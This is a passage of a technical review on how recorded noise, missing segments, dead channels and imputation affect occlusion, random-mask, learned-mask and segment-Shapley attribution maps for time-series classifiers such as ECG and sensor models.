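For ECGs, researchers can use real noise instead of random numbers. The MIT-BIH noise stress test database contains recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefact. Venton, Harris and colleagues added these recordings to 2,678 filtered ECGs in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021). Their network classified the ECGs as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or ST depression (a lowered stretch after the main spike).

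The network was an image classifier, so each ECG was first converted into a scalogram or an attractor. A scalogram shows which frequencies are present at each moment. An attractor plots the signal against delayed copies of itself, which shows the shape of the beats and removes the heart rate. On clean ECGs, the network's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors.

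Adding baseline wander to the test ECGs lowered the score of the network trained on clean ECGs by less than 0.04. Electrode movement, motion artefact and the mixture of all three lowered it by about 0.1 with scalograms and about 0.2 with attractors. The drop was largest for normal ECGs. Baseline wander therefore did the least harm to the classifier, although slow drift should be the worst noise for a window with equal weights.

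This does not contradict the linear result, because a network that responds to the shape of a beat can ignore a constant offset. Attractors also remove baseline wander by design. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the three kinds of noise were not equally strong. Venton and colleagues scaled the mixture to between 5 and 10 dB and then multiplied each separate noise by the same factor. Some recordings were also too short to contain much drift, and the motion recordings contain some baseline wander.

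Drift may make an occlusion map unreliable even when it doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. If drift has lifted a stretch of the ECG well above zero, overwriting a window there with zeros creates a step at each end, and the network may respond to the steps as if they were sharp waves in the heartbeat. Without drift, zeroing the same window would create almost no step. Removing the drift before occlusion, or using the local average as the replacement value, should prevent this.

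Motion artefacts are harder to avoid. At 500 samples per second, a 0.2-second window contains 100 samples. One cycle of a 2 Hz artefact lasts 0.5 seconds, so its errors can keep the same sign throughout the window. In the equal-weight model, they can then change the score up to ten times as much as white noise of the same power.

No one seems to have directly tested occlusion maps under recorded noise. Venton and colleagues measured only classification, and mention that work with other attribution methods was under way. A paired test could use mostly their data. It would add recorded noise and white noise of equal power to the same ECGs and compare the maps at several window lengths. If the linear result carries over, lengthening the window should help much more against white noise than against recorded noise.

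*LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses aircraft faults from flight recordings with 15 sensor channels and 2,048 time steps, and includes a small test of occlusion and gradient methods under noise. On a single recording, the occlusion map kept its stepped shape under mild noise and flattened under heavy noise, while the plain input gradient was the most sensitive of four methods. One recording is weak evidence, but the result contrasts with the linear model, where the gradient is the list of weights and does not change with noise. The gradient's sensitivity must therefore come from the network's non-linearity. Occlusion compares outputs across a large change to the input, so small local variations in the network's response affect it less.

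Training with noise may make occlusion maps steadier. Venton and colleagues found that a network trained on the noisy mixture lost less than 0.05 when tested on clean ECGs, far less than the clean-trained network lost on noisy ones. For a linear model trained to minimise squared error, adding white noise to the training data increases the average error on each example by exactly *σ*²‖*w*‖², where *w* now covers the whole input. Training therefore favours smaller weights, which also make the map less noisy because the same quantity sets the size of the errors in the occlusion scores. However, smaller weights also shrink the clean scores, so the correlation improves only if the noise term shrinks faster than the differences between the windows' clean scores.

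## What missing segments and lost channels do to an occlusion map

Noise alters the readings under an occlusion window, while a gap removes them, so software has to fill in other values. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) notes that monitoring software usually substitutes the channel's mean from the training data. Occlusion fills its windows with the same kind of value, which has odd effects on the map. No published experiment seems to have compared occlusion maps before and after realistic gaps, so most conclusions about how gaps affect the maps have to come from the definition of occlusion.

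### Why a gap scores zero

Suppose the software fills a gap with the same replacement value that the occlusion window writes. If window *i* lies entirely inside the gap, the occluded copy is identical to the recording, so

*R̃*ᵢ = *f*(*X̃*) − *f*(*X̃*⁽ⁱ⁾) = *f*(*X̃*) − *f*(*X̃*) = 0

This holds for any network that always gives the same output for the same input. The lost signal does not appear in the formula, so the score is zero whether the gap covers a broad beat or a quiet stretch between beats.

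*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features. In a linear regression with one input variable, a missing value replaced by the mean has a Shapley value of exactly zero, whereas the occlusion result also holds for nonlinear models.

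A gap in the signal can influence a model's output and still score zero. If a three-second dropout leaves a flat line of zeros in a heart recording, a classifier may label it a pause in the heartbeat. The flat line caused that diagnosis, but it scores zero when occlusion also replaces values with zeros, because the input doesn't change. Replacing the flat line with plausible heartbeats would reveal its influence, because the pause label would disappear.

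The rank of a gap is also meaningless. A gap comes last in a map of absolute values, but in a signed map it ranks above every segment that counts against the class, such as segment 4 of the four-segment ECG, which scored −0.04. It seems better to leave gaps blank when plotting the map.

### Edges and mismatched fillings

An occlusion map can assign importance to missing samples because it averages the scores of all the windows that cover each sample. Suppose a signal recorded at 125 samples per second has a two-second gap (250 samples), and a 60-sample window moves across it one sample at a time. The 191 windows that lie entirely inside the gap score zero, but only the middle 132 missing samples are covered solely by those windows and so are certain to score zero. The other 118 share windows with surviving signal and can pick up some of its importance. If the last sample before the gap is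 the only important one and hiding it lowers the output by 0.5, the first missing sample scores 0.49.

Windows that extend into the gap also hide less real signal. In a linear model with weights of 1 and readings 1 above the replacement value, a full 60-sample window scores 60, but one with 20 samples in the gap scores 40. After averaging over the windows that cover each sample, the last real sample scores 30.5 and the first missing one 29.5. The map therefore slopes smoothly from 60 to zero and doesn't show where the gap begins. In a recurrent network, the effects can also continue after the gap, for up to two seconds in the tests by Resta and colleagues.

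If the value that fills a gap differs from the value occlusion replaces it with, the gap gets a false score. In a linear model, each missing sample's score is its weight times the fill value minus the replacement value. Suppose an accelerometer outputs 0 g when it fails, and occlusion replaces samples with the channel mean of 1 g. With the same weight, a gentle movement that reads 1.1 g gets a score of 0.1 times the weight and a failed sample gets −1 times the weight, so in absolute value the failure looks ten times as important as the movement.

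Linear interpolation avoids most of these false scores. If the samples next to the window also lie in the gap, interpolation reproduces any straight-line fill, whether it is zeros, the mean, the last valid reading or a sloping line.

A deliberate mismatch can be useful, though. If filling the gap with another plausible signal lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the diagnosis depends on the software's arbitrary choice of filling. Repeating this with many plausible signals gives a range of outputs, which indicates how much the lost signal could have changed the prediction.

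### Two beats and three models

A gap also changes the scores of the remaining signal. Suppose a recording contains two beats, *a* and *b*, each with a value of 1, and the replacement value is 0. The table shows the score of beat *a* in three simple models, before and after a gap sets *b* to 0.

| Model | Output before and after | Score of *a* before | Score of *a* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 1, then 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
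| (*a* + *b*)/2 | 1, then 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 1, then 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The maximum represents a classifier that requires only one of the two abnormal beats, so when *b* is missing, the output depends entirely on *a*. The minimum represents a classifier that requires both. Hiding either beat lowers its output when both are present, but if one is already missing, hiding the other has no further effect. In the average, each beat contributes separately, so losing one doesn't change the other's score.

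The same gap therefore raises the score of *a*, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, depending on the model, and each map is correct for its model. A stability test that discards recordings whose prediction changed would discard the recording for the minimum model and keep it for the maximum model. The test would then report that the maximum model's map is unstable, even though this is the only model whose output the gap did not affect.

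Real classifiers are rarely this extreme, but redundancy can still have a large effect. Suppose one broad beat gives a probability of 0.90, two give 0.99 and none gives 0. With both beats present, hiding either lowers the probability by only 0.09. After one is lost, hiding the other lowers it by 0.90, so the remaining beat's score rises tenfold even though the prediction has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.90. If the model instead takes the maximum over ten beats, eight can be lost without changing the map, but losing a ninth raises the remaining beat's score from 0 to 1.

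The clean recording is enough to predict these changes. Losing *b* and then hiding *a* produces the same input as hiding both, so the score of *a* after the loss is the drop from hiding both beats minus the drop from hiding *b* alone. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the maximum and 1 − 1 = 0 for the minimum. With the 73 windows per waveform that Chen and colleagues used, testing every pair takes 2,628 extra model runs, or about 4.5 seconds at the speed they measured on an ordinary processor.

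### When a whole channel fails

A dead channel also scores zero if it is filled with the same value that occlusion substitutes, because occluding it then changes nothing. The scores of the other channels depend on how the network combines them. ECG leads, for example, share much of their information, and the atrial-fibrillation model in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* stays accurate with many leads missing.

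Body-worn motion sensors seem less interchangeable. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (2026) removed one of three sensors at a time from an activity-recognition network. Macro-F1 fell from 0.696 to 0.492 without the left sensor, 0.435 without the right and 0.365 without the trunk sensor. The three losses add up to 0.80, more than the network's entire score, which would be impossible if each sensor contributed a separate share. The network probably needs several sensors together, although part of the loss may occur because inputs with a missing sensor differ from its training data.

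Software engineers can also test channels with realistic faults instead of zeros. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) does this for models that estimate one quantity from other sensors' readings. It applies ten kinds of failure at increasing severity to one channel at a time and attributes the loss of accuracy to that channel. This is essentially occlusion with a fault as the replacement value, so it also underestimates the importance of channels that can substitute for each other. Making those channels fail together would show this importance.

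### When software fills the gap from other signals

Imputation fills gaps with estimates based on other readings, and it can move importance onto a sensor that recorded nothing. Suppose a model's score is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and the second channel is dead. The first reads 5, and the software estimates the second as 0.8 times the first, which gives 4. The output is 13. Replacing each channel with zero in the completed array gives:

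| Procedure | Score of channel 1 | Score of dead channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Impute first, then occlude | 5 | 8 |
| Occlude first, then impute | 13 | 0 |

In the first row, the dead channel ranks highest even though all its information came from channel 1. The second row comes from repeating the imputation for every occluded copy, so hiding channel 1 also removes the estimate made from it. Both results are correct, but the first explains the network alone, while the second also accounts for the imputation, so an engineer who wants to know which physical sensor mattered needs the second.

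The difference is greatest when a whole channel is missing. *From Reconstruction to Imputation* (2026) studies this case by withholding one channel from each test window. Any information the method restores that is specific to that window must then come from the other channels.

Imputation can also make a map look stable when the evidence is missing. If the software copies *a* into the gap left by *b*, all three simple models produce the same output and scores as before. But if the real *b* was a normal beat, the classifier now detects a pair that never existed. The opposite problem arises when the imputation ignores a regular pattern. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) illustrates this with a series of similar spikes. Replacing one spike with an average changes the input so much that an explanation could wrongly mark the spike as important, whereas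 replacing it with another spike would change little.

Direct evidence about imputation and explanations comes mostly from tables rather than time series. Vo and colleagues removed 20 to 80 per cent of the values at random from datasets on housing and diabetes and filled the gaps in six ways. They then fitted linear regressions and compared the Shapley values with those from complete data. For the housing data with 20 per cent missing, the mean squared errors of four of the methods were:

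| Filling | Error in predictions | Error in Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| missForest (random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| DIMV (a Gaussian model) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| MICE (repeated regressions) | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Column mean | 0.254 | 0.175 |

Filling missing values with the column mean gave predictions nearly as accurate as those from DIMV, but the error in the Shapley values was more than three times as large. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether imputation has preserved the explanation.

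Vo and colleagues found an even larger Shapley error, 0.354, for XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly. This comparison is less convincing because the reference was a linear regression, and the two models could disagree even with complete data. On the housing data, the error stayed near 0.35 from 20 to 80 per cent missing, so the gaps probably weren't its main cause. On the diabetes data, it rose from 0.063 to 0.224, which is better evidence that gaps increase the error.

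Feature importance shifts similarly in medical tables. In the cancer data used in *Machine learning with the TCGA-HNSC dataset*, imputing the treatment fields doubled the relative importance of treatment. The importance of some features without imputed values also changed, but the random forest's area under the ROC curve rose only from 0.668 to 0.675. *Missing value imputation on gene expression data using bee-based algorithm* reports larger changes in leukaemia data with 5 per cent of values missing. After imputation, the two highest-ranked features lost all their importance, and a feature with none rose to second place. However, these features were picked as examples of large changes.

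Better imputation may reduce the distortion. *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* used simulated data for which the Shapley values should be symmetric. For a random forest, MICE produced less skewed values than mean imputation for 21 of 25 features. For XGBoost, MICE did better than a generative neural network on only 15 of 25, which is hardly better than chance. In all of these studies, the model was also trained on the imputed data, so the results combine the effects of changing the input and changing the model. A paired test on a fixed network would separate the two effects.

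### When readings are missing for a reason

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can go missing. Radio interference that interrupts a signal at arbitrary moments leaves data missing completely at random. An electrode that comes loose during exercise leaves data missing at random if an accelerometer records the exercise, because that recording accounts for the gap. A sensor that cuts out whenever its own reading gets too high leaves data missing not at random, because the loss depends on the values that are lost. *Evaluating the Cyclical Hybrid Imputation Technique (CHIT)* finds that few imputation studies test all three.

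In hospital records, the decision to measure something is itself informative. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* models intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by encoding the pattern of observations along with their values. Classifiers that receive an availability mask, such as *MASCIT* (2026), can also use this pattern.

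Suppose a model predicts a sepsis risk of 0.1 for a patient without a lactate test (a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis), 0.5 after a normal result and 0.8 after a high one. For a patient with a high result, replacing it with a normal one lowers the predicted risk by 0.3, while deleting the test lowers it by 0.7. The other 0.4 comes from the test having been ordered, which occlusion misses if it changes only the value. For an untested patient, deleting the missing entry changes nothing, so occlusion gives it a score of zero, even though the absence of a test is evidence against sepsis and inserting a normal result would raise the predicted risk to 0.5.

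A missing value can get a high attribution score even when its absence carries no information. When Vo and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the housing data completely at random, missing incomes still had Shapley values of up to about 1.6 in an XGBoost model. The model had learned to treat these entries differently.

*Contimask* (Moebus, Braun and Holz, 2025) develops an explanation method for irregularly sampled time series. Ten consecutive blood pressure readings may span ten minutes for one patient and two days for another, so a window of ten readings has no fixed duration. The paper therefore translates existing perturbation methods into continuous time and determines when they still apply.

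Many of these methods learn a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each reading. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), for example, perturbs a reading using the same feature's values at neighbouring times. Small changes in the mask cause small changes in the input, so gradients can guide the search for a good mask. But the mask changes a reading's value without removing the reading, so the output of a model that relies on when doctors took measurements may not change.

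Contimask can instead delete a reading, as if nobody had taken the measurement. Because a reading is either present or absent, this change has no useful gradient, so Moebus and colleagues search for masks by neuroevolution, which repeatedly varies neural networks and keeps the best performers. On a real sepsis-prediction task with 90 per cent of the data missing, they detected how structural differences in the data can bias the models. For instance, a model might treat frequent measurement as a sign of illness regardless of the results. This shows that deleting observations is useful, but it does not test whether a map stays the same when more readings go missing.

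### Training with failed sensors

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) tests whether networks that tolerate failed sensors also tolerate noise. Kurosawa combined 28,462 recordings of ground movement, vibrations along an optical fibre in a borehole, and vibrating machinery. Each recording has eight channels of 256 samples, and the network has to decide whether the recording contains an event. During training, Kurosawa set each channel to zero independently with probability 0.2, but always kept at least one.

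Kurosawa compared his own network, CEPHALON, which has eight parallel branches and three output stages, with simpler ones trained the same way. He also trained a version of CEPHALON without simulated failures. On clean recordings every network had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99. Under damage the areas were as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

| Network | 4 channels lost | 7 channels lost | Noise at −5 dB |
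|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON without simulated failures | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| Convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

The two convolutional networks handled lost channels best but detected almost nothing at −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the signal. A model that tolerates lost channels may therefore not tolerate noise.

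Kurosawa attributes CEPHALON's resistance to noise mainly to training with simulated failures. Training without them lowered its result at −5 dB from 0.899 to 0.603, whereas switching off all but one branch and one output stage lowered it only to 0.853. But the convolutional networks had the same training and still failed, so the training cannot be sufficient. He suggests that it works in combination with CEPHALON's more flexible early layers, which he did not test separately.

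The training also included some failures far more often than others. Each channel was dropped with a probability of 0.2, so about 4.6 per cent of the training examples lost exactly four channels, but fewer than one in 10,000 lost seven. This may be why training with simulated failures raised CEPHALON's result by 0.241 with four channels lost and by only 0.043 with seven.

Kurosawa measured detection and did not compute attribution maps over time, but he did report how much CEPHALON relied on each channel. It relied on individual channels only when trained without simulated failures. This suggests that training with simulated failures makes a network behave more like the maximum, with several channels able to support the same decision. On a clean recording, each channel would then have a low occlusion score, and the remaining channels' scores would rise as others failed.

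If so, training that makes predictions more robust could make maps less stable, and noise would easily obscure the pattern in such low, even scores. But the training also makes the model familiar with all-zero channels, so occluding a whole channel with zeros should measure lost information more cleanly. This benefit may not extend to occluding shorter windows, which the training did not include.

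### How to test maps with gaps

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) comes close to a paired test of how gaps affect a map. It uses an occlusion window covering three time steps of one sensor to explain networks that predict the remaining useful life (RUL) of engines. Its stability test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the normalised readings, recomputes the map and measures the rank correlation between the absolute scores in the two maps. A separate faithfulness test sets up to 40 per cent of the readings to zero, starting with the highest-scored, and tracks how the prediction changes.

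Recomputing the map after each of these deletions and comparing it with the original would turn the faithfulness test into a test of how gaps affect the map. Deleting the most important readings first is harsher than most real failures, so the test would also need to include randomly placed gaps and sensors that fail for the whole recording.

A comparison of the clean map with the map from the incomplete signal should leave out the gap, because its score is zero by construction. In the earlier six-segment example, the clean scores were 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.00. If segment 1 is lost and the others keep the same scores, the Pearson correlation between the two maps falls to 0.20. If segment 6 is lost instead, the correlation stays at 1, because that segment already scored zero. Across only the surviving segments, the correlation is 1 in both cases. Researchers can report this figure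 together with the share of the clean map's importance that fell inside the gap, which is 50 per cent for segment 1 and zero for segment 6.

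## Whether random, learned and segment-level masks give steadier maps

Single-window occlusion tests each segment only with the rest of the recording intact. If the windows do not overlap, each segment's score also depends on a single altered copy, so any odd output from the network on that copy directly affects the map. When a recording contains two redundant beats, each scores 0, but if the electrode loses one, the other's score jumps to 1. Hiding several segments at once, in many combinations, might give steadier scores.

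### Averaging over random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published for images in 2018, hides a random selection of the input, runs the model and repeats this with many other selections. Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022), in *TimeREISE*, adapted it to time series. The importance of time step *t* is

*R*ₜ = Σ *m*ₙₜ *f*(*X* ⊙ *m*ₙ) / Σ *m*ₙₜ

where both sums run over the masks *n* = 1 to *N*. The entry *m*ₙₜ is 1 if mask *n* keeps step *t* and 0 if it hides it, so *R*ₜ is the average output over the masks that keep the step. Multiplying by the mask sets the other readings to zero.

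RISE keeps each part of the input with one fixed probability. TimeREISE combines several probabilities and segment lengths, and can hide different time steps in different channels. It draws each mask on a coarse time grid and stretches it to full length by interpolation, which softens the mask's edges. Finally, it rescales the map to between 0 and 1.

Suppose random masks, each keeping each segment with probability 0.5, are applied to the earlier classifier that needs only one of two broad beats. Every mask that keeps either beat gives an output of 1, so both beats score 1. A quiet segment scores 0.75 because one mask in four hides both beats. If a gap then destroys the second beat, the first still scores 1, while everything else, including the gap, drops to 0.5. After rescaling, the surviving beat scores 1 with or without the gap.

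Random masks are less help against noise. In a linear model where segment *i* adds *c*ᵢ to the output and each mask keeps a segment with probability *p*, the average over very many masks is

*R*ᵢ = constant + *p*Σ*c*ₖ + (1 − *p*)*c*ᵢ

Only the last term differs between segments, and *c*ᵢ is the ordinary occlusion score with zero as the replacement value. The map is therefore the occlusion map scaled down and shifted by a constant. Noise in the recording changes *c*ᵢ in the same way in both methods, so their correlation with the clean map is the same.

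More masks reduce only the sampling error, which arises because a finite number of masks never hides the other segments in perfect balance. In the table, noise typically changes a segment's score by 0.03, the output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across masks, and half of the masks keep the segment.

| Masks | Sampling error | Effect of noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
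| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Averaging over masks can help a neural network a little more than this, because it reduces the part of the noise's effect that depends on which other segments the mask hides. Errors in the segment itself remain because every run uses the same noisy recording. Averaging several networks leaves these errors in place for the same reason.

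Mercier and colleagues point out that the number of model runs depends on the number of masks and not directly on the size of the input. This saves a lot of time on recordings with many channels. However, if the linear model's output is spread evenly over more segments, each segment contributes less, and the number of masks has to grow in proportion to the number of segments to keep the map equally clear.

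### Learning which parts to keep

Learned-mask methods search for a small part of the recording that is enough to reproduce the model's output. Dynamask, the method in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, optimises a separate mask for each recording. TimeX, which Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023) present in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, trains a network that produces a mask for any recording in a single pass. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, TimeX++.

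The loss that such methods minimise has three main parts:

loss = output error + *α* × size + *λ* × jumps

The output error is the difference between the model's outputs on the original and the masked recording. In TimeX and TimeX++, each reading has a probability *π* that the mask keeps it, and these probabilities are the attribution map. The size term adds up, over all readings,

*π* ln(*π*/*r*) + (1 − *π*) ln((1 − *π*)/(1 − *r*))

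This penalty is zero when *π*, the probability of keeping a reading, equals a target *r* that the user chooses. With *r* = 0.1, the penalty is 1.76 at *π* = 0.9, so the mask shrinks. TimeX++ uses *r* = 0.5 by default for attribution maps, which makes the penalty 0.37 at both *π* = 0.9 and *π* = 0.1. This default therefore pushes probabilities towards 0.5 instead of shrinking the mask.

The jumps term averages |*π*ₜ − *π*ₜ₊₁| over time and channels. A continuous block of any length adds two full jumps, while two separate spikes add four. Joining the spikes therefore reduces the penalty by two jumps, even if the samples between them are irrelevant.

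Optimising a mask can make the map unstable in a way that occlusion does not. In the example with two redundant beats, keeping either beat alone reproduces the output perfectly. The two masks also have the same size and the same number of jumps, so their loss is equal. A trace of noise or a different starting point for the search may therefore move the highlight from one beat to the other.

Stopping the search early and randomness during training can also affect the result. TimeX draws its masks and some of its replacement values at random during training. Once trained, it always produces the same map for the same recording, but a second training run may produce a different explainer. The explainer is also a neural network, so noise can cause errors in its maps even if the classifier still predicts correctly.

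TimeX may depend heavily on the model it explains. On synthetic four-channel series with known important regions, Zheng and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve for three kinds of classifier:

| Method | Transformer | Convolutional | Recurrent (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.702 | 0.130 |
| TimeX++ | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.405 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.330 | 0.598 | 0.237 |

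Some of the drop in the last column may come from the LSTM itself, because integrated gradients also had its lowest score there. But TimeX scored roughly twice as high as integrated gradients on the transformer and about half as high on the LSTM, so the trained explainer probably failed as well.

Queen and colleagues argue for binary masks over continuous ones because partial masking distorts the shape of a signal. For example, if a classifier uses only the largest reading, a mask of 0.5 turns a reading of 10 into 5, and a mask of 0.9 turns a reading of 4 into 3.6. The classifier still uses the first reading, although the mask ranks the second as more important. A binary mask avoids this problem and stays the same under very small changes in the input, except that a reading close to the threshold can flip from fully important to irrelevant.

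Zheng and colleagues' noise test for TimeX++ concerns counterfactual explanations, which are altered recordings that the classifier assigns to a different class. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 at randomly chosen time steps in finished counterfactuals from two synthetic datasets. With noise at half of the time steps, the classifier still assigned more than 80 per cent of them to the intended class. The test doesn't measure how steady attribution maps are, because it left the original recordings clean and compared no maps.

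Even for counterfactuals, the classifier's confidence probably explains much of the result. On one of the two datasets, the counterfactuals from TimeX++ started with an average probability of 0.96 for the intended class, while those from CONFETTI, a competing method that performed badly under the noise, started at 0.51.

### Sharing credit between segments

*GroupSegment-SHAP* computes Shapley values for segments instead of single features. The value of segment *i* out of *n* is

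*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*C* with *i*) − *f*(*C*)]

The sum runs over every combination *C* of the other segments, |*C*| is the number of segments in *C*, and *f*(*C*) is the model's output when only those segments keep their readings. The fraction is the share of all segment orders in which exactly the segments in *C* come before *i*. If we start with a blank recording and restore the segments one at a time, the Shapley value is the change in output when segment *i* is restored, averaged over all orders.

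With two redundant beats there are only two orders:

| Order of return | Change from beat *a* | Change from beat *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion scores both *a* and *b* at 0, because masking either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, which add up to 1, the difference between the output on the full recording and on a blank one. If a gap destroys *b*, the Shapley value of *a* rises from 0.5 to 1, half as much as its occlusion score, which rises from 0 to 1.

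However, Shapley values don't show whether one beat would have been enough, because a classifier that needs both beats also gets values of 0.5 and 0.5. Single-window occlusion does show this, since it scores the beats 1 and 1 for that classifier, so a careful user might compute both.

In a linear model, masking a segment changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which segments are masked. Its Shapley value therefore equals its occlusion score, including any error caused by noise.

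Exact calculation is impractical with many segments, since 30 segments have more than a billion combinations. GroupSegment-SHAP therefore averages over a sample of random orders, which reintroduces sampling error. In the two-beat example, each order gives either 0 or 1, so the average has a typical error of 0.16 over 10 orders and 0.07 over 50. The paper's running-time tests use between 10 and 50 orders. That may be enough to find a dominant segment, but two segments whose true scores differ by 0.05 could easily swap ranks between a clean and a noisy recording, even if the noise didn't change their true scores.

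### Sampling error in the 2022 tests

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared 12 attribution methods on six datasets, using a convolutional network and 100 test recordings from each dataset. They measured sensitivity, which is how much a map changes after a small change in the input, and infidelity, which is the mismatch between a map's scores and the output changes caused by perturbing the input. Lower values are better for both. The table gives the average sensitivity over the six datasets for most of the methods.

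| Method | Random draws? | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | no | 0 |
| Occlusion | no | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | no | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | no | 0.15 |
| Sampled Shapley values | yes | 0.50 |
| LIME | yes | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | yes | 0.85 |
| GradientSHAP | yes | 0.93 |

("Random draws" means sampling while computing the map. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on randomly perturbed copies, while KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP are two ways of estimating Shapley values.)

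According to the benchmark, perturbation methods do better on sensitivity and gradient methods do better on infidelity. Occlusion fits the first conclusion well, but sensitivity differs more between methods that sample and methods that don't. All four sampling methods scored about 0.5 or more on sensitivity, and none of the others exceeded 0.15. If the sampling methods drew fresh samples for every perturbed input, much of their sensitivity was sampling error, which more samples would have reduced.

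The gradient methods lead only slightly on infidelity. A gradient method had the lowest infidelity on five of the six datasets, tying with Dynamask on one of them, and occlusion had the lowest on the sixth. But the best and worst of all 12 methods differed by only 7.2 per cent on average.

Dynamask's perfect score is unimpressive because it comes from its binary mask. Mercier and colleagues tested how useful the highlighted readings were by starting from a blank recording and restoring the readings in order of importance. On one dataset of brain recordings, occlusion needed 16 per cent of the readings to recover 90 per cent of the original predictions, while Dynamask needed all the readings. Mercier and colleagues had cut Dynamask's optimisation from 1,000 rounds to 100 to save time, but they report that this did not change the overall results.

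TimeREISE also relies on random masks, yet it did well in the sensitivity test in its own paper. Mercier and colleagues used InceptionTime networks on 17 datasets and perturbed 100 recordings from each dataset ten times each. TimeREISE had an average sensitivity of 0.053, compared with 0.064 for occlusion, 0.145 for integrated gradients and 0.218 for LIME. One likely reason is that TimeREISE generates its masks once per dataset. If the clean and perturbed recordings use the same masks, their maps share much of their sampling error, so comparing the maps doesn't reveal it. Computing the map for the same recording twice with different masks would reveal that error.

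TimeREISE's average advantage over occlusion comes almost entirely from one dataset of pedestrian counts with 24 time steps, where TimeREISE scored 0.047 and occlusion 0.218. Without that dataset, both average 0.054. TimeREISE was steadier on 10 of the 17 datasets and occlusion on 7. Of the two ECG datasets, TimeREISE was steadier on one (0.011 against 0.025 for occlusion) and occlusion on the other (0.087 against 0.157 for TimeREISE).

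Both studies used only small random perturbations. Neither measured how the maps change under drift, motion artefacts, missing segments or dead channels, so their rankings may not hold for recordings from a loose electrode. Redundancy matters much more when a whole beat disappears than when every reading changes slightly, and the argument for random masks and Shapley values is stronger when a beat is lost.

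### When the recording decides the segments

Occlusion windows stay in the same place regardless of the signal. Some newer methods derive the segments from the recording, which gives more natural boundaries, but noise can then disturb those boundaries too.

*InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with many equal segments and merges neighbours step by step. Each merge must keep adjacent segments distinct and must not weaken the effect of time-reversing the most important segment, measured by the drop in the correct class's probability. Segments are scored by summing integrated gradients, so this is not an occlusion method, but it tests the value of segments directly.

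Tran and colleagues compared InteDisUX with LIMESegment, which applies LIME to segments, on 12 datasets and five network designs. InteDisUX was more robust on 8 of the 12 datasets, but its average robustness score was only slightly higher (0.76 against 0.74, where higher is better). On the ECG dataset, LIMESegment was clearly ahead (0.78 against 0.62). They interpret the results as resilience to noise, but the main paper states no noise level and includes no test with missing segments.

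A more informative comparison in the paper changes the scoring and the segments separately. Keeping LIMESegment's segments but replacing its scoring with integrated gradients improved robustness on only 5 of the 12 datasets. Keeping the gradient scores and choosing the segments by distinctness improved it on 11 of 12. The choice of segments therefore seems to matter more for stability than the scoring method.

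They also show how badly random sampling can work with few segments. LIMESegment used three segments per recording, which allows only eight combinations of hidden and visible segments, so 100 samples mostly repeat the same eight inputs. If the model puts all eight in the same class, every segment can get a score of zero.

GroupSegment-SHAP uses the training data to group channels that depend on each other. Then, for each recording, it cuts each group into segments wherever the distribution of its readings changes. A long flat gap in an ECG would probably get its own boundaries, which would also change the neighbouring segments. The method's ECG segments last at least one second, so a shorter gap would share a segment and a score with the surrounding signal.

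The paper's stability test could not detect such effects because it changes only the set of reference signals. On one recording from each of four datasets, GroupSegment-SHAP's maps stayed highly similar across the ten reference sets, while KernelSHAP's varied most. But GroupSegment-SHAP uses only each channel's average from the reference set. If each set contained about 3,000 training recordings, the maximum in the main experiments, those averages would hardly have differed, so similar maps would be expected.

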